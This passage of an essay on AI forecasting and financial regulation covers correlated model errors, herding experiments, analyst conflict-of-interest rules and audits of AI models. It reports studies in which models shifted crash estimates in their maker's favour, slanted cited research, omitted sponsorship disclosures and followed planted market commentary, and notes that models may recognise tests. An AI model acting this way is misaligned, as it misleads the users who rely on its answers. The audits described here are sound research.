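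The evidence on how ChatGPT affects trading is mixed. Cheng and colleagues report that trading with ChatGPT's help made share prices more informative in the long run. In data for 2023 and 2024, retail selling pushed prices down for some minutes, and they recovered over the next three to five days, as one would expect after an overreaction. The recovery was weaker during ChatGPT outages. After retail buying, however, prices tended to keep rising, much as they did after analysts' buy recommendations. Xiaoxue He argues that selling is the cleaner test because people can sell only shares they own and think harder about selling. Even so, in the main test the difference between outages and ordinary hours is significant only at the 10% level. A study by Even-Tov and colleagues of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT gives some evidence against herding. During the ban, the shares in investors' portfolios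 became more correlated and the portfolios more volatile.

Both accounts could hold at different times. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* models early adopters as bringing new information into prices and later adopters as mostly adding shared errors, so price efficiency rises and then falls as use spreads. In the data, efficiency rose most for the companies most exposed to ChatGPT, and the gains peaked about ten and a half months after its launch, around October 2023. The eight outages that Cheng and colleagues studied all came before that date, while the sample of 21 outages extends through 2024. This timing fits the model, but there are too few outages on either side of the peak to be sure.

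LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025. The paper improves on the earlier method by treating simultaneous outages at several providers as a separate category, which deals with the problem of investors switching to a rival.

Studying what changes during AI outages cannot capture all of AI's influence, because software written with an AI's help keeps running when the AI is down. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of 5,868 outages across 30 AI providers, pairs the outages with records of automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. Outages stalled the release of new trading code, but bots already running continued as before.

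All the outage results above measure access to a general chatbot, which people may use to summarise an earnings report without asking for a forecast. They also cover a period before AI systems could match the best human forecasters. AI use has since spread. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions and 24% named herding as a concern.

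### Models that are wrong together

Investors who consult different AI systems could still make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and compared the models' errors, measured as the stated probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

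Correlation of this kind limits the value of a second opinion. *N* equally good forecasters whose errors have an average correlation ρ are worth as much as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, so someone who checks ChatGPT's answer against Claude's and Gemini's gets little more than one opinion.

But the figure overstates how far the models reason alike, because unpredictable events alone produce correlated errors. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each estimate it with a separate random mistake of about ten points. If the event happens, both forecasts are about 50 points too low, and if it doesn't, both are about 50 points too high. Across many such events, the correlation between their errors is 0.96. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at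 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research rather than from the same questions.

In Spiro's results, all three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, about half that of the best model (lower is better), so much of the models' error was avoidable and not just bad luck. The crowd could follow the news, while the models had only the question and some background.

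A cleaner test uses questions about past events, where chance plays no part. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models search for evidence and decide how prediction-market questions had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. A majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their mistakes had been independent, but it did worse because the models tended to fail on the same questions. The errors of DeepSeek and Llama had a correlation of 0.689. The usual reason was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading evidence. Models from different companies will tend to make the same mistake if they read the same bad article.

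Newer models look no more independent of one another. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models, from versions 4.1 to 4.6, and two smaller Qwen models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On events from mid-2025 onwards, the correlation between models' squared errors averaged 0.62. It was 0.75 among the Claude models and 0.53 between Claude and Qwen. On older events, which the Claude models could have met in training, the overall average was 0.42. Li, Li and Cong attribute the difference to models making similar cautious guesses on unfamiliar questions. These models could not search the web, so the result may not carry over to systems that do, and Spiro used a measure other than squared errors. I expect web search to both lower and raise the correlation, since it replaces cautious guesses with evidence, but often the same evidence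 for each model.

Averaging many runs of one model, as the Bridgewater system does, also cannot remove the errors that all the runs share. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents built on a single model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market made up of them was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%.

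Whether people absorb these errors is a separate question. Spiro took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and checked whether the crowd's forecasts had moved towards the forecasts the models would give. They had, slightly, but they had also moved towards the truth, and after adjusting for that Spiro found no significant effect of the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Spiro reckons that a proper test needs about 500 questions. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters who were comfortably beating the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

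The models may have learned their biases from people. Before ChatGPT launched, the crowd's forecasts tended to be too high on the same subjects as the models' forecasts, especially technology. But this comparison covers only five subject areas, and the resemblance disappeared after the launch.

### Copying the market price

Some AI forecasts may be derived from market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who submitted that price unchanged would score 70.93 on these questions, where higher is better. Superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but 442 of the 527 entries do significantly worse than the price. The organisers' own baseline models score 51.5 when they are not shown the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 when they are.

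Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw, and says nobody has established whether the leading systems do anything different. In one anonymous entry among the top 30, 67% of forecasts fell within half a percentage point of the market price. Some of this closeness is to be expected, because half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would land close to the market. Dominus warns that a forecast's similarity to the price does not show how the system reached it. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that the current 36% seemed about right.

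Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system matched the market. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market in the low 90s and the AI below 90%. Rates were cut, but one correct forecast is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgment.

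An AI forecast that copies a market price gives nobody a reason to trade, which limits its power to move the market. But it can mislead readers who take it for independent evidence. An investor who sees both the market and an AI system at 60% may think that two sources agree, when there is only one. And if people who used to do their own research come to rely on such a system, less new information reaches the price it copies.

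### AI traders in experiments

Herding usually means following other traders against one's own information. Hansen and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists expressing their own views, tested AI systems for herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which finance professionals traded an asset worth either 0 or 100, but replaced the professionals with 32 AI agents running on four models. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier traders did.

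When every trader was sure to have a signal, the AI agents followed theirs in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In a harder version, where there might be no news to trade on, the AI agents followed theirs in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. The professionals herded in about 5% to 6% of decisions, and the AI agents never did.

The agents avoided herding largely because they ignored what other traders had done, which was sometimes a mistake. In one session, four purchases and one sale had taken the price to 62. A trader with a bad signal should still have valued the asset at 83 and bought it, because the earlier purchases were strong evidence of good news. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued it at 30 and sold. When the economists prompted the agents to make the most profitable decision, the agents herded 47% of the time and their average expected profit roughly quadrupled. The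 agents' decisions also depended on the colours of the signals. When red meant good news and green meant bad, the share of rational decisions fell from 98.5% to 50.8%.

This does not contradict the evidence from outages, because each agent in the experiment starts with its own private signal, whereas investors who share a chatbot may not. Real investors who ask the same chatbot about a company receive similar answers, and they can end up on the same side of the market without watching each other.

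In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested for that kind of sameness by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each response that simply corrected a gap between the price and the asset's true value. The rest of the response was more alike between more capable models, but not significantly more alike between models from the same company. The trend with capability is based on only seven models, which form 21 pairs.

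Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which AI agents gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, more AI agents brought the price closer to the true value. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, likewise found that AI traders price an asset close to its fundamental value. But when Ross and colleagues showed every agent commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high, the price in a market made up entirely of AI agents strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with random traders. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment measures how readily they follow instructions as well as how readily they believe false claims.

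### Why sensible people lean too hard on a public forecast

A shared forecast can cause trouble even if nobody is foolish. Suppose thousands of investors each privately estimate a share's value, and each estimate is typically off by $10, but in different directions. Their average is almost exactly right. An AI service then publishes an estimate that is also typically off by $10. An investor who cared only about being right would give the AI's estimate and their own equal weight.

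*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) adds a second motive, the wish to act as others do. An investor who plans to sell next month, for example, cares what other people will pay then. Everyone sees the public estimate, so it is a better guide to what others will do than private research is. In the model, each person gives the public estimate a weight of α / (α + (1 − *r*)β), where α and β are the precision (one divided by the variance) of the public and private information, and *r*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the wish to match others. If the two are equally precise, the public estimate gets a weight of 80% when *r* = 0.75, compared with 50% when *r* = 0.

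| Situation | Typical miss of one investor | Typical miss of the average of all investors |
|---|---|---|
| No public forecast | $10 | Almost nothing |
| Public forecast, *r* = 0 | $7.07 | $5 |
| Public forecast, *r* = 0.75 | $8.25 | $8 |

Each investor is better off with the forecast than without it. But the investors' average estimate, which is closer to what sets a market price, goes from almost exactly right to $8 wrong, because their private mistakes cancel out while the mistake in the public forecast remains.

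A public forecast can also leave each investor worse off, but only if it is poor. If the published estimate were typically off by $40, investors should give it a weight of about 6% but would give it 20%, and each investor's typical error would rise from $10 to $11.31. In the model, a public forecast at least as precise as people's own information always helps them individually. Lars Svensson's reply, also called *Social Value of Public Information*, describes the 2002 result in its subtitle as "Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con". An AI system that forecasts as well as the best humans is more precise than most users' own information, so a regulator who asked only whether each customer gains would have little to object to.

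### Honest research that too many people follow

As in the bank example, the rules for analysts impose no extra duties on an honest, unconflicted forecaster when too many people follow her at once. This gap has mattered less with human analysts because several usually cover a large company, they often disagree, and most of their calls have no visible effect. Chatbot use is far more concentrated. Kohli cites a figure of 80.5% for one provider's share of worldwide use in September 2026.

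The rules also apply to each report separately. Loh and Stulz could test a recommendation because it had an author, a date and a price reaction. A chatbot's answer to one investor is unlikely to be material on its own, so a regulator who examined answers one at a time would find nothing material, even if together they moved the market.

Requiring a greater variety of AI providers does little in Kohli's simulation of AI agents that manage clients' savings. At current concentration, the agents' opinions amount to those of about two independent investors, however many clients they serve. Perfect diversity among providers would raise this only to 3.5, because the models agree so much anyway, and it would not reduce the worst market-wide sell-offs. Shared opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, while the sell-offs came from automatic rules that cut clients' risk at the same moment.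 Combining varied thresholds for those rules, trades spread over several days and pauses when AI trading grew too heavy made the worst sell-offs 63% smaller, at no measurable cost to clients.

These results come from a model, and they are in tension with the outage study's evidence that shared opinions raise market-wide volatility. But the outage study looks at ordinary five-minute price movements, while Kohli looks at the worst 1% of five-day falls. If Kohli is right, the useful rules would apply to the brokers and wealth managers who carry out the trades, not to the people who write the forecasts. Supervisors would also need to know the total volume of AI-driven orders across all platforms, which no single firm can disclose. The Mills Review of AI in British retail finance has called for system-wide monitoring.

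## Conflicts of interest: rules that separate research from those who gain by it

The forecaster who set off the bank run had no stake in the bank. Stock analysts in the late 1990s did gain from what they published, because the companies they wrote about paid their employers. Most of today's rules on research date from the scandal that followed.

### What the analysts wrote in private

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), hires investment banks as underwriters to set the price and find buyers. In the 1990s US underwriters often kept 7% of the money raised. Companies wanted a bank whose analyst would recommend the shares afterwards, so a friendly analyst could earn her bank far more than investors would pay for her research.

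In April 2002 Eliot Spitzer, then attorney general of New York, published internal e-mails from the brokerage Merrill Lynch. In them, Henry Blodget, the firm's best-known internet analyst, called InfoSpace "a powder keg" and "a piece of junk" while Merrill was telling clients to buy its shares. Merrill rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), and for about two years Blodget's group gave no company a 4 or a 5. In one e-mail he threatened to start rating shares as he saw them, whatever the effect on the firm's other business, unless his managers gave him clearer instructions. Merrill paid $100 million to settle and admitted no wrongdoing.

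Jack Grubman, who covered telecoms at Salomon Smith Barney, raised his rating on AT&T in November 1999. Within months his firm had a leading role in selling shares in AT&T's wireless business. He later claimed in an e-mail that he had raised the rating to help the head of Salomon's parent company win a boardroom fight, in return for help getting his children into a sought-after nursery school. He then said he had made the story up.

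E-mails show motive in a handful of cases, but Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, had already measured the bias across many companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Shares rose 2.7% on average when the underwriter's own analyst issued a buy recommendation and 4.4% when an analyst at another firm did, so investors partly discounted the underwriters' advice. They didn't discount it enough, because the shares recommended by outside analysts did better by about 18 percentage points over the next year.

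Part of that gap may arise because a company tends to hire the bank that thinks most highly of it. The underwriter's analyst may then sincerely believe in the company without any pressure from a banker, and separating her from the bankers would not change her opinion.

### The settlement and the rule that replaced it

Ten banks agreed to the Global Research Analyst Settlement with the SEC, Spitzer and other regulators in April 2003, and two more joined in 2004. Reported sums differ. Roland (2025), in *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement*, gives $875 million in penalties and repaid profits. The first ten banks also promised $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education, bringing the total to about $1.4 billion. Blodget paid $4 million and Grubman paid $15 million, and both accepted lifetime bans from the industry.

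The settlement set rules to stop bankers from influencing research reports. Bankers could no longer help decide which companies analysts covered or how much analysts earned, and a bank could not tie an analyst's pay to its banking revenue. Research departments got their own managers and budgets. Analysts could not help bankers pitch for business, and someone from the legal or compliance department had to chaperone most conversations between them. For five years, each bank also had to buy reports from at least three independent research firms and offer them to its customers alongside its own.

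Rule 2241, which FINRA adopted in 2015 to replace a 2002 rule, applies similar ideas to the whole brokerage industry. It keeps bankers away from draft reports, bars them from supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and bars analysts from soliciting banking business. A firm that helps manage an IPO must generally wait at least ten days before publishing research on the company, a delay known as a quiet period. A report must disclose whether the analyst has a financial interest in the company, and whether the firm owns 1% or more of its shares or has recently earned banking fees from it. Separate rules restrict trading before a report and require analysts to certify that the report reflects their own views.

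For a decade the large banks were subject to both the settlement and Rule 2241. In June and December 2025 they asked to end what was left of the settlement. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, they complained that it banned direct contact between bankers and analysts, with narrow exceptions. A banker could not ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public research call or listen silently while an analyst spoke to a company's managers, though Rule 2241 allows both.

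The SEC consented to modifying the settlement on 5 December 2025. Its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) gives two reasons: Rule 2241 now addresses the same conflicts, and the settlement was written in the expectation that new rules would supersede its terms. The courts also had to agree. Case records at NYU Law show that Judge Jennifer Rochon granted Morgan Stanley's request on 16 December, and Cook's *Time to Move On* reports that the court has approved the modifications. Robert Cook runs FINRA, whose rule replaced the settlement, so he has an interest in the argument.

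Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* that the change could corrupt analysts again. He was most concerned about the loss of the chaperones, and cited an analyst at a firm outside the settlement who had improperly solicited business from a company planning an IPO. Cook replies that FINRA punished that firm, but also punished several settlement firms over the same offering, so the chaperones had not stopped them. The case shows that the settlement didn't always prevent misconduct, but not how many improper solicitations the chaperones prevented. Simpson Thacher's *SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) expects little practical change, because Rule 2241 covers most of the same ground.

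### Whether research improved

*Buys, Holds, and Sells* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2006) found that 74% of analysts' outstanding recommendations were buys in mid-2000 and only 2% were sells. Three years later, 42% were buys and 17% were sells. The proportion of buys began to fall two years before the first of the new rules, while technology shares were collapsing, so regulation can explain only part of the change. The study attributes some of it to a 2002 requirement that each firm publish the proportions of buys, holds and sells among its ratings. Those proportions were useful because shares upgraded to "buy" by the firms that used the rating least outperformed those upgraded by the firms that used it most by about half a percentage point a month.

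Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, come closer to isolating the effect of the rules by comparing analysts whose firms had banking ties to a company with analysts whose firms had none. Before the rules, analysts with such ties were more likely to issue optimistic ratings. Afterwards they were no more likely to do so, but they remained reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Buy recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and negative ones became more common and less informative. Overall, recommendations became less informative.

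So the rules were better at curbing undeserved praise than silence about bad news. The evidence for requiring the purchase of independent research was also mixed. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007) compared investment banks with independent research firms from 1996 to mid-2003. The independents' buy recommendations earned almost eight percentage points a year more than the banks', but the banks' hold and sell recommendations did better by about 4.5 points.

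Critics of the rules mainly argue that they reduce the research available to investors. Banking fees used to pay for analysts, and a bank barred from profiting from coverage has less reason to supply it. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda (2025), in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, blames the settlement's era of regulation for a large drop in research on small and medium-sized companies. The mechanism is plausible, but he doesn't compare the twelve settlement firms with other firms, which should show the settlement's own effect. Trading commissions, which also paid for research, fell in the same years, and in 2018 European rules made fund managers pay for research separately. Cook, who also wanted the settlement ended, attributes the decline to a variety of factors.

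### Disclosure can backfire

Disclosure is cheaper than separation because nobody has to give up any business. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosure helps. Some participants guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers, who were also participants, examined the jars closely and sent each guesser a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, others when it was high.

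| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, with the conflict hidden | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, with the conflict disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Advisers exaggerated more when guessers knew about the conflict. Guessers discounted the advice, but by less than the extra exaggeration, and they earned the least money when the conflict was disclosed. The study suggests that disclosure made advisers feel entitled to exaggerate and also gave them a reason to, since they expected guessers to discount their advice.

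These were short encounters between strangers over small sums, whereas an analyst has a reputation to lose. Disclosure can also work by changing what the adviser does. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it tended to turn it down. This is relevant to AI companies that can still decide which conflicts to accept.

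### The conflicts of an AI provider

A brokerage's conflicts come mostly from its banking clients and its own holdings. A company whose chatbot answers questions about nearly everything has a wider range of conflicts.

The most obvious conflict of interest concerns the AI company's own value. Users ask chatbots whether AI shares are overpriced, and the answer may affect the chatbot's maker and its backers, which include other AI companies. Google owns part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. Brokerages generally avoid this problem by not publishing research on their own shares. A chatbot that refused every question about its maker would be less useful, although users could ask a rival chatbot instead.

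OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and said that they would be labelled and would not influence answers. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reports a preliminary US study of 50,000 prompts in which advertisements appeared in 25–30% of commercial queries by August. AI companies also pay publishers for material. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, note that OpenAI's deal with the media group Axel Springer lets ChatGPT use articles from *Politico* and *Business Insider*, so a contract can affect what evidence an answer draws on.

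An AI company's business customers are the closest match to a bank's IPO clients. A company that sells AI services to an airline may also tell the public how likely that airline is to go bankrupt. The audits described below do not test for this conflict.

A government can fund an AI developer, buy from it and regulate it at the same time. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared the Chinese model with one of OpenAI's and found that DeepSeek-R1 worked state-aligned narratives into seemingly neutral answers, especially in Chinese. It sometimes answered in Simplified Chinese when asked in Traditional Chinese, which may have inflated the result. The study did not test forecasts, but a similar slant in them would matter to anyone asking about Taiwan or the Chinese economy.

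People also use one AI company's model to assess a rival's, which creates the same conflict of interest that bank analysts face when they rate the shares of competing banks.

### Audits of loyalty to the maker

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a forecast. In it, a user says they are thinking of investing in a particular AI company and asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years. The team changed only the company's name and collected 1,000 answers for each model, company and wording of the question.

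Three of Anthropic's Claude models gave lower chances of a crash when the user mentioned Anthropic than when the user mentioned another company. The gaps were 2.3, 3.2 and 6.5 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT models showed no gap, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic when the user mentioned Google.

Some difference would be legitimate if a model had interpreted the question as being about the named company's prospects. So the team ran a second test, in which the company was only tagged in a tweet and the question was whether *any* company would reach human-level AI with language models by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 was still about 3.2 points more optimistic when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

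In a third test, a user asked for research papers to help choose between an interesting job and a better-paid one at a different company. One paper, often used to argue that people can make a dull job more interesting, appeared in 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The choice of papers can slant such a list even if every paper is real and every summary is defensible. Some analysts with banking ties created a similar slant after 2003 by avoiding negative ratings.

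In the bubble test, Claude's answers often included a disclosure that Anthropic had made it, but rarely a warning that its estimate was biased. An investor who read the disclosure would still have received the biased estimate. The tests also make Claude look worse relative to other companies' models, because the team developed most of them on Claude models.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, studied tone instead of forecasts. They used 25 kinds of prompt to ask 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had other models score how favourable each response was. Their partiality score is 0 if a company's models treat its scandals the same as other companies' scandals, and 1 if they are as favourable as possible to their maker and as harsh as possible to the other companies.

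| Maker | Partiality over news stories | Forecast of an AI crash when the user names the maker |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | Not tested |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 2.3 to 6.5 points lower |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | No shift |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | Not tested |
| Meta | −0.003 | Not tested |
| Google | −0.011 | 1.2 points higher |

The first four partiality scores are statistically significant and the last three are not. On the judges' five-point scale, xAI's score amounts to about 0.6 of a point. At all four companies with a significant bias, the newest model was the least partial. Newer models could be less biased, or they could be better at recognising a test.

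Models don't always favor work labeled as their own. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) had models grade plans for defending computer networks and switched the labels saying which model had written each plan. On average, seeing its own name on a plan did not change the score a model gave. Betley and colleagues found a modest self-preference in a similar test, where coding agents picked the best of several answers to general questions. The subject may explain the difference, since a network plan gives the grader more to check.

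A three-point shift matters little to one investor, because the true chance of a crash is far more uncertain than that. But one chatbot may give millions of people the same shift in the same direction, and no single user could detect it. If a model's answers to the same question typically vary by ten points between runs, an auditor needs about 175 answers under each company name for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap.

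### When the sponsor is in the instructions

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models standing instructions, as an operator would, that suggested favouring sponsored airlines. A customer then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one costing almost twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Models also recommended it more often to customers who seemed rich.

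In a related test, the customer had already chosen a cheaper flight and the model could bring up the sponsored one. When the models did so, GPT-5.1 left out the sponsorship in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%. Claude's low rate of sponsored recommendations in the first test is therefore weak evidence of how open it would be about sponsorship in the second.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on ten open models and two older OpenAI ones. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Asking for a table is an easy defence for a customer choosing between two flights, because it can show their prices side by side. It helps less when someone asks whether an airline will survive the year, because the answer is a single probability with nothing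 to compare it with.

Both studies included the sponsor's wishes in text the model could read. They show what happens without an information barrier, but not that ChatGPT's actual advertisements influence its answers. OpenAI's promise to keep advertisements and answers separate resembles a bank's promise that its analysts don't talk to its bankers, and outsiders need some way to check it.

Checking is hard because auditors usually query models through the developer interface, which is easier to control but can behave differently from the consumer product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent 117 real shopping questions to the consumer and developer versions of ChatGPT, moments apart. On average, the two versions shared only 12% of the websites they displayed as sources. *Relative Bias* (2025) found that Meta's consumer chatbot handled questions about Meta unusually, while the freely available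 model underneath it did not. This may be why Finke and Casper, who used developer access, found nothing for Meta. A rule would have to require tests of the product that people use. The European Union could do this through the independent audits it requires of ChatGPT, which it designated a very large search engine in August 2026.

### Bias that nobody ordered

Spitzer could prove his case because analysts and bankers had written to one another, but there may be no such correspondence to explain why an AI system is biased. Finke and Casper give three possible explanations for their finding that models play down their own company's scandals: the company may intend it, the company may cause it by accident, or a model may develop the behavior in a way that nobody designed.

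There is some evidence of deliberate steering. Finke and Casper cite a statement by xAI's head of engineering that someone had changed Grok's instructions to screen out sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They also note that Anthropic asks Claude in its published principles to be even-handed on political topics, but also to be quite cautious about actions that would harm Anthropic's reputation. The second instruction might make Claude's answers about Anthropic gentler, even if its writers only meant to prevent lawsuits.

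Accidental bias can start with the training data. If the data includes internal documents by employees who admire their company, the model may learn their tone. Bias can also come from what the data lacks. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes research in which models trained in the US gave systematically more optimistic forecasts for Chinese companies, because of uneven training data. Other research it cites found that models favour the shares of large companies. These biases can arise without anyone applying pressure, and it is hard to say who gains from them.

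Barriers stop people from passing on pressure, but they do little about a habit that a model has learned from public text. They also did little about analysts who sincerely admired a company that had hired their bank.

### What a barrier would have to separate

Some of Rule 2241 carries over directly to AI developers. The people who sell advertising, manage investments, or court governments and large customers would have no say over the training data, the guidelines for rating answers, the written principles or the standing instructions. The provisions on pay have a counterpart in the training objective, the score that a developer adjusts the model to increase. Rewarding a model for answers that led to sales for advertisers would be like tying an analyst's bonus to banking fees. A rule could forbid any reward tied to such revenue, and an inspector could check training records for violations.

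A second barrier would keep information from the model itself. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to pick the best of several answers, each labelled with the name of the model that had supposedly written it. The agents favoured answers attributed to more capable models and, less strongly, those attributed to models from their own developer. Telling the agents to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers, which hid the labels, removed it in both.

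Withholding the company's name works for grading, but not when the question is about the company, such as whether to invest in Anthropic. For those questions, a developer can use the auditors' swap test, asking the same question with different company names and then correcting or publishing any difference in the answers. A regulator could never have asked Blodget the same question a thousand times with a different client each time, but this is routine with an AI model. The test works whether the bias came from an order, an accident or the training data.

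Publishing the gap would resemble the 2002 requirement that firms publish their proportions of buy and sell ratings, which helped readers judge how far to trust a firm's optimism. It would also be more informative than a line in the answer admitting to a conflict. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) would go further. It proposes treating chatbots like professionals who owe loyalty to their clients, and would require a provider to disclose a conflict, remove it or decline to answer. The jar experiment suggests that disclosure is the weakest of these three options.

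A second opinion is also more useful here than it usually is with AI. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, but they are biased towards different companies, so asking a rival's chatbot about Anthropic removes at least the bias towards Anthropic. This takes the user a minute and serves roughly the same purpose as the settlement's independent research.

Strict separation, such as a ban on advertising around financial questions, might leave poorer users with worse answers or none. Advertising helps pay for the free and low-cost versions of ChatGPT, as banking fees once paid for research on small companies. Letting advertisers buy space beside the answers, but not influence the answers themselves, avoids most of that harm, provided that somebody outside the company tests whether the separation holds.

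### The SEC's attempt at a rule for algorithms

In July 2023 the SEC voted 3–2 to propose a rule for brokers and investment advisers, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*. One concern was that trading apps could learn which prompts make customers trade more, which earns the broker money and often costs the customer.

The rule would have covered any algorithm, model or similar method that predicts or guides investment behaviour or outcomes, whenever a firm used it in dealing with investors. The firm would have had to determine whether the technology took the firm's own interests into account, and whether that put those interests ahead of the investor's. If it did, the firm would have had to remove the conflict or neutralise its effect. Telling the investor about the conflict would not have been enough. Firms would also have had to test the technology,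 adopt written procedures and keep records.

Critics said the definition was too broad because it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. The proposal counted any consideration of the firm's interests as a conflict, however trivial. It also departed from existing law, under which an adviser can often deal with a conflict by disclosing it and getting the client's informed consent. Brokers and fund managers added that a firm could not certify a complex model it could not explain, and would stop using it. Uyeda, who later welcomed the end of the research settlement, was one of the two commissioners who voted against the proposal.

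The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others left over from the previous leadership. It said it did not intend to finalise them and would issue a new proposal if it decided to act.

The objection about breadth was a good one, but the objection about unexplainable models looks weaker after the 2026 audits, because a swap test needs only a model's answers, not an explanation of them. Betley and colleagues measured a 6.5-point gap without knowing its cause. The proposal also requires more than disclosure, which fits the evidence from the jar experiments and from a chatbot that mentions its conflict but still shifts its estimate.

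Even if it had taken effect, the rule would have covered only brokers and investment advisers. A broker that put a chatbot in its app would have had to test whether the chatbot favoured the broker's own products. The developer of a general chatbot would have had no such duty, even if investors asked that chatbot the same questions.

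## Sincere opinion and proven accuracy: when a forecast misleads

A forecaster with no conflict of interest can still mislead people. She can publish a number she doesn't believe, or leave out information that would make readers doubt it. US securities law can punish both, but it does not punish her for being wrong. Regulators also make some forecasters publish their past calls so investors can judge their accuracy. Applying these rules to an AI forecasting system means first deciding what counts as its opinion, because it can answer the same question differently each time.

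### When an opinion counts as a false statement

The leading case concerns Omnicare, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes. Before selling shares to the public in 2005, it filed the registration statement that the SEC requires and said there that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. That section covers untrue statements of material fact in a registration statement, and investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

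An appeals court had held that the funds could sue Omnicare if its opinion turned out to be incorrect, according to ABA Journal's *Misleading corporate statements of opinion can be basis for investor suits*. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that standard in March 2015. Courthouse News quotes Justice Elena Kagan's paraphrase of Omnicare's statements as "we believe we are obeying the law". The funds accepted that Omnicare sincerely believed this, so proving the belief wrong would not make the statement false.

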